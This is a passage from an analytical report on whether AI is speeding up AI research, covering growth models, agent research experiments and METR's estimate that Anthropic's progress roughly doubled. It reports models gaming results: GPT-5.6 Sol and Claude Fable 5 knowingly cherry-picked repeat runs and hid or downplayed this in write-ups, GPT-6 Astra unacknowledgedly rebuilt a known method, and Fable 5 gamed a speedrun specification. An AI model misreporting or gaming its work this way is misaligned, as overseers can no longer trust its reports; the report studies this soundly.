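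This weakens Davidson's argument from history. He reasoned that large experiments cannot have been essential, because algorithms kept improving as they became scarcer. If most of the measured improvement came from using the Transformer at ever larger scales, that improvement could have continued even as discovery slowed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of r may be too high for the same reason.

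It also means that discovery takes more computing power. According to Gundlach and colleagues, an innovation that will matter enormously at large scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, at small scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, although such training became very important for later systems. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says the debate depends largely on whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

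Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the size of the training run limits how useful an algorithm can be. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms would then raise capability only up to a certain level. Even superintelligent researchers who never needed to run an experiment would have to wait for new chips before their discoveries made any difference.

However, the results of Gundlach and colleagues rest on a long extrapolation. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and they extended the trend to training runs that used many thousands of times as much computing. A small error in the slope would greatly change the estimate for those runs. Even so, when they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out much of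 what companies have worked on since, including reinforcement learning.

Better data are a rival explanation for the rapid progress. Ho points to DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much computing to train. He also notes that models improved during the year before he wrote, although training runs had hardly grown. Better data explain that more easily than larger scale does. If better data are behind the progress, AI researchers might be able to keep making progress on the same chips by writing better training material, and a verbally superintelligent system should be well suited to that work. However, a model trained on another model's outputs does not usually surpass it, so this method mostly reduces the computing needed for existing abilities.

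Incentives may also explain why so many innovations have worked best at large scale. For years, companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that would suit larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as university labs with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

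Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found some evidence that AI research can advance without much computing power. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power was used to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight advanced chips, or to the amount of computing used to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that did use substantial resources, the computing required has doubled every year. But Barnett counted all innovations equally. If a few of them produce most of the gains, the half that small experiments can find may account for much less than half of the progress.

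Ho thinks software efficiency is improving about tenfold a year, much faster than the figure behind many estimates of r. That alone would make an explosion more likely, but after allowing for scale, he considers one less likely than he did before. He leans towards thinking that shortages of computing power will prevent it, and puts the probability of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at roughly 15%. This is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for almost the same event. They disagree more about which way the evidence points than about how likely the outcome is.

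### Experiments on the experimenters

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring σ directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, but they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

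The survey would be easy to run, but it probably could not answer the question. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 41% under Cobb-Douglas, by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No manager can tell 38% from 41%, yet research speed has no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas and can never reach six times the original if ρ is −0.4. The differences become large at a hundred times the labour, when research runs at 10, 6 and 3.9 times its original speed. A company cannot hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give one team a hundred times as many AI researchers as another, so the version with AI labour is more informative as well as cheaper.

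Epoch AI suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of computing power, and repeating the work of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models. The second project would show whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing as the trend implies. But it would itself be limited by computing power, because a full-scale test takes as many chips as a full-scale training run, and only a few companies have that many.

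## How much of AI research can be done by verbal ability?

A company with all the chips it wanted would still need humans or AI to do the research. AI researchers work mostly in text and code, so the working definition of verbal superintelligence covers nearly everything they do. A system that beat the best humans at every such task, including choosing what to study, would by definition be a superb AI researcher.

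Nobody can test a system on every verbal task, so in practice people will call a system verbally superintelligent because it wins debates, passes exams, proves theorems and writes working programs. Such a system might still be poor at the parts of research that nobody has turned into a test.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against expecting an AI that is unusually good at one kind of mental work to be good at others, as people often are. Like Pinker, they define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve in its environment. They see no neutral way to weigh all the possible goals and environments against each other, and therefore no single scale that can rank all minds by intelligence. An IQ test may be a fair guide to a person's wider abilities, but that is at best a fact about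 humans.

Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI has a different design and history and combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we are not used to. An image classifier can label huge numbers of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. So neither an outstanding result nor a ridiculous mistake on one task shows what else a system can do. Proving a famous theorem or failing to count the letters in a word is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI can run a research programme.

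This shows that an AI can be better at some things than at others, but not how large the difference can be. Among the leading models, the gaps between verbal skills are modest. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall in a test covering eleven professional fields but did badly at software engineering. But a computer can check both proofs and programs, so a link between skill at mathematics and skill at programming is little evidence about work that no computer can check.

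### Is language enough?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it can reach superintelligence. He gives three reasons in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

Text is unusually easy to predict because there are a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Scientists deal with this kind of problem by ignoring details they cannot predict. For example, they can use the ideal gas law to calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. LeCun thinks that finding such abstractions is at the root of intelligence, and that models trained to predict every detail of their input are badly suited to finding them.

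He also thinks an intelligent system needs a "world model", which predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. The system can then search for actions that achieve its goal. A pure language model produces one word after another without any search, and systems that generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive kind of search. Finally, companies pay experts to write example answers, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and a model can fail badly on one that its training did not cover.

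LeCun has a stake in this argument, since he chairs the company AMI Labs and says he puts all his effort into the alternative approach. His objections are also weaker for AI research than for most other sciences. He grants that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, the system can check its own work. A model can search for a solution by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again, so it doesn't need to predict what the code will do.

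Newer models can also learn the rules of unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, with the model using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model, though. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

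LeCun's point about world models still applies when experiments are expensive. If only a large training run can show whether an idea works, a researcher has to predict the result, and a model that succeeds by trial and error loses its main advantage.

### The work of an AI researcher

Splitting the job into tasks helps show where that matters. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI companies' research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has a list of 378 task categories but has published only totals.

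Five kinds of work matter most here. All are verbal under the working definition, but they differ in how soon anyone can tell whether the work was good.

| Work | Example | How people find out whether it was good |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write a program that trains a model | They run it |
| Running experiments | Compare two versions of a training method | They get a score, often within hours or days |
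| Managing large training runs | Notice that a run is going wrong and rescue it | The run recovers or fails, at great expense |
| Judging results | Decide whether an improvement is real or luck | They repeat the experiment, or others try to build on it |
| Choosing questions | Decide which problem deserves six months' work | They may have to wait years |

AI has made the most measurable progress in coding. METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. The measure then became less reliable. One estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of its figures for that model robust, but concluded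 that the model could not fully automate AI research.

AI is also good at experiments with a single, well-defined goal. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that optimized a piece of code for the protein-folding program AlphaFold to run over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to the best human ones but carried it out better. Some human contributions are more fundamental, such as Muon, a training method that came out of original mathematical research and cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest by 21%.

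A precise goal also gives a system something to exploit. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 excelled at the task, and also at following the rules literally while missing their purpose.

There is less public evidence about managing large training runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is a real part of the job, but a mistake with a small model costs far less than one in a company's largest run.

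AI researchers who spoke to Owen for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. Two experiments in 2026 tested this expectation.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to come up with ideas, code them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for about four months, and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

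On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time. The improvement also seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models overstated their results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so anyone who repeats a run often enough and keeps the best score can make a useless method look good. Both recognised that this would inflate their scores and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeat runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Researchers have to check every such report, so more AI output can create more work for them.

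The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build it, got several bad results and gave up. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result, so having the right idea was not enough to reproduce it.

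SDPO is a demanding benchmark because it worked, and most people's ideas for new training methods presumably don't. A fairer benchmark would be what a typical human team achieves with the same chips. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research, which may partly explain its poor result.

### Two unpublished questions

The information about Fable 5 comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test with no target score. The test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

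Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate allowance for GPUs and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this kind of grading to anonymous review because conference decisions are partly luck. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

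The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. But the agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Eleven collaborators had predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, and nine expected that they would.

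The main problem was how the agents responded to disappointing results, not a shortage of ideas. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses interesting and similar to their own early ones. But in the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it started writing a paper arguing that no such approach would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

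The agents could describe a flaw without recognising that it was fatal. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again. The reviewer had mentioned the most serious flaws, such as hand-picked examples, alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

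This is the clearest evidence that research judgement can lag behind verbal skill, and it suggests a different picture from the 2024 interviews. The hard part was deciding what a bad result meant and what to do next, rather than the engineering or the first idea. This judgement may be trainable, because if an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, a company can use its verdicts as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

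Opus 4.8 also fell short at plainly verbal tasks. Both experts complained that the prose was impenetrable, and both papers exceeded the page limit. A system that surpassed the best humans at every verbal task would not have made these mistakes, so the experiment shows what happens before AI reaches that level.

To check whether the failures were specific to Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. GPT-5.6 Sol used real data where Opus 4.8 had mostly relied on artificial changes, but still failed to make a new contribution. Opus 4.8 had left more than half of its $3,000 unspent in both projects, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It began testing a candidate solution at scale only after spending most of the money, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

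The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers.

Some related weaknesses have already shrunk. To support their findings, Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models, including Opus 4.8, failed to get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 do improve substantially over ten games. But learning from a lost game is easier than learning from a failed experiment, because a game's rules make it clear who lost.

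### The tasks left over

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to any task that AI cannot do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do only a hundredth, 100 times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original work that AI does, and s is how many times faster AI does that work than people do.

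| Share of work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Making AI's share of the work another ten times faster hardly matters when that share is half, but it makes the whole project more than five times as fast when the share is 99%. Increasing the share from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the overall speedup tenfold, as much as increasing it from nothing to 90%. Progress could therefore seem disappointing for years while AI takes over most of the job, and then speed up sharply as it takes over the last few tasks.

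*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of Kirgis's team, uses Amdahl's law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some tasks may do little for AI progress overall. They suspect that some bottlenecks have gone unnoticed because other problems are currently holding research up. One known bottleneck is the shortage of chips for experiments.

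However, Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a company can change the list. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might not need to write memos for each other. Cheap AI labour might also partly make up for poor judgement. A team that cannot tell which of twenty ideas is best can test all twenty, if it has enough chips.

### More tasks or more copies

In the basic model of a software explosion, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

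His alternative separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research a given set of chips produces on those tasks. If AI gets better or cheaper at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency. Both improve as the general level of AI technology, A, rises:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

research per chip on the other tasks = c × A^η

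The exponent μ (mu) sets how quickly the human share shrinks, η (eta) sets how quickly efficiency grows, and c is a constant. With a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, acceleration sustains itself only if both of these hold:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] > 1

As before, λ measures how well extra research effort translates into progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. But σ now measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so every task matters to some extent.

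Gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI produces ever more code and experiments, but people cannot keep up with the tasks that still need them. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the same chips have to be spread across all of them. The AI workforce then grows too slowly to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress slows.

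In this model, acceleration can continue even if people always keep some share of the work, as long as that share shrinks fast enough. The limit is also looser than Amdahl's, because abundant work on the other tasks partly makes up for the scarce human work. If people kept a tenth of the tasks and AI labour were unlimited, total research effort could rise about 370-fold with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, compared with tenfold if σ were zero.

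Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. The useful work AI gets from a given amount of computing has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold. That gives an estimate of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's task length, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Long tasks make up a small part of the total work in his data, so each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. If AI could do half the work now, it could do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two. He credits a little under half of the task-length trend to better software, and gets capability returns of 3.45.

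The uncertainty is large. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency condition failed. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

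That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The experiments with agents call this into question, because Opus 4.8 worked on the engineering for days without human help but still made bad decisions within hours. If judgement does not improve along with task length, people could still be needed for a tenth of the work, however long AI can run unsupervised. The capability condition would then eventually fail, though research effort might first grow tenfold or several hundredfold, depending on σ.

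However, agents do their best work on the kind of progress that Tadepalli considers scarcer, which is making systems cheaper or faster. A computer can score these improvements, and AI as Normal Technology expects them to come quickly, though it doubts they will lead to an explosion.

In this model, a system far better than human researchers at choosing what to study would count only as more efficient, so the calculation leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

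### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks AI self-improvement is real but loses some of its gains to friction. In his March 2026 Interconnects article, *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model helps to build a better one, each improvement is bigger than the last, and no friction builds up. He expects friction to undermine all of this, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

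Lambert's first friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. He says agents can improve one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score may be no more useful. The two experiments support him. Agents have beaten people at speeding up code, but they produced neither a competitive training method nor a publishable answer to an open question. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna is a partial counterexample, because Lambert thinks the last few per cent of performance is hardest to get in post-training.

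Lambert also expects little benefit from adding more and more agents. He writes that one researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models will also tend to try similar things. Neither experiment tested large numbers of agents. In the work by Kirgis and colleagues, however, a main agent directed several helpers and caught all five errors they made in reporting results. AI can evidently do some of the supervising, so the number of agents need not be limited to what one person can direct.

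Lambert's third friction is politics, because people decide which projects get chips and are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to a system working alone. He does not consider this a large obstacle, and it would shrink if people trusted agents more. Agents will not earn that trust with reports like those in Epoch AI's test, which left out how the models had inflated their scores.

Friction alone would not make progress linear. Suppose each round of self-improvement would make AI 50% better, but friction wastes two-fifths of the gain. AI still gets 30% better each round, which is exponential growth. For progress to become linear, friction would have to waste a larger share of the gain each round. Lambert expects this because he thinks advanced systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex. But part of his evidence is an old argument that patents per person peaked between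 1850 and 1900, which is only weakly relevant to AI.

Lambert's worry that AI will not find the next fundamentally new method has held up better, though he expects it to be excellent at refining existing ones. SDPO refined existing methods, and no model matched it in Epoch AI's test, even with access to the paper.

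## Has AI already made AI research faster?

Anthropic's staff use Claude in their research every day, so if AI can speed up AI research, the company's records should show it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. The share was over 80% in June, according to Tom's Hardware. Infobae also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

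Research involves more than code. Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the research AI leads. According to ratings by the company's own models, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

If Claude did that 26% instantly and had no effect on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because a project that Claude leads may wait just as long for chips as one led by a person.

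### Why counting code is misleading

In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The next quarter's figure was 45 times. The two figures may count code slightly differently, but no published estimate of Anthropic's progress shows anything like a fivefold rise over one summer.

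When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers ask for code they would not have written otherwise, such as a throwaway tool or a fourth version of an experiment. Some of it is useful, but on average it is less valuable than the code they would have written anyway. AI may also use more lines for the same job, and somebody still has to decide what to build and whether the result is good.

The volume of code is still some evidence that AI has sped up research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code implies that AI coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which Anthropic's caveat makes doubtful, and he noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him. His estimate is much smaller than eight because research also depends on things other than code. In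 a simple formula where code and everything else matter equally, and only code increases, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research, and 45 times the code gives 6.7 times.

Asking people how much AI helps them is not much better. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers report very large gains, but METR had already found such reports to be quite unreliable.

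A better approach is to ignore the code and the opinions, and measure whether the models themselves are improving faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to do this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

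The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models and forecasts for a future one. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this removal, and it did. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

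The main remaining public evidence is AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic compiles from its own test results. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A straight line on this kind of index corresponds to exponential growth in what models can do, so a line twice as steep means that each doubling takes about half as long.

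Other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers instead of Anthropic's alone, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is too high. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the evidence that nobody else can see, was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

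All of this applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. In the controlled tests of research agents, AI did much worse when it had to decide what a disappointing result meant. METR's interviews fit that pattern. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

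METR is much less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about its pace. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of those thought it was the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, which is also redacted in the published report.

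There are some reasons to trust METR's finding despite the missing evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose models of AI progress are widely used in this debate, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic also independently reached a similar number. In August, it publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

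The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules treat a doubling of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as an early warning that AI research may be becoming hard to control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said the models might already have crossed that threshold.

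### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

A day after METR published its findings, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling was a much bigger event than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She works backwards from the pace of progress to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher.

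Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute is growing no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates used earlier in this report give a similar answer. Computing power growing 4.5-fold a year amounts to 2.17 doublings, and algorithms that double in efficiency every 4.5 months add 2.67, for a total of 4.84. For that total to double to 9.68 while computing power still adds only 2.17, algorithms have to add 7.51, which is 2.8 times as many as before. Because METR's estimates are uncertain, Cotra widens her range to between 2 and 3.

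Next, she accounts for experiment compute, using a Cobb-Douglas model that gives compute and labour equal weight. If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

Finally, the uplift needed to sustain the faster pace depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide ever more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift may have reached about 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from their internal models.

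A labour uplift of 10 is a very demanding standard, and is not the same as giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra compares it to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that they think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes testing such claims by asking whether the company would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour. Earlier in 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much, even though the company's employees had estimated a fourfold gain.

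Better models speed up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's, shows how much depends on the word "if". Anthropic has just made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The table shows how long each further two years' worth of progress would take if the pace rose by the same factor each time.

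| Pace after each instalment | Next instalment (months) | The one after | The third | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 year |
| Rises by 50% | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| Rises by 20% | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5 years |
| Stays the same | 12 | 12 | 12 | never |

All four rows fit METR's estimate equally well, because they start from the same year and differ only in what happens next.

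Cotra's own reasoning also contains an argument for the lower rows. If AI has multiplied labour by about 10 and progress has only doubled, the shortage of experiment compute and harder ideas are cancelling out most of the extra labour. By the same arithmetic as before, ignoring harder ideas, doubling the original pace takes an uplift of about 8 and quadrupling it would take about 41. AI would therefore have to become about five times as useful again for the second doubling, and harder ideas would raise that requirement further. This could still happen quickly, since staff estimates of their own uplift have risen from about 4 to about 12 within 2026, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

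### Chips for the extra ideas

Cotra assumes that the computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose model of an explosion separates efficiency from capability, thinks this is probably wrong. If AI lets researchers produce four times as many ideas, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), he argues that accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

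He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power used for research. Suppose AI multiplies labour by four:

| Labour | Research compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | unchanged | 4^0.55 = 2.1 times |
| unchanged | 4 times | 4^0.45 = 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 2.1 × 1.9 = 4 times |

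AI labour alone roughly doubles the pace of AI research. The pace quadruples only if research compute grows as much as labour does, so crediting AI with the whole fourfold speedup would ignore the contribution of the extra chips.

Tadepalli uses the exponents to divide the credit, giving 55% to labour and 45% to compute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. This is consistent with METR's statement that training compute had not sped up, because research compute, the chips used to test ideas, is separate from training compute.

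This changes Cotra's inference substantially. It required algorithms to improve about 2.8 times as fast, which would take about eight times the labour if compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.8 times as much labour and compute if the two rose together. A threefold uplift is also easier to believe than a tenfold one, because METR found that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

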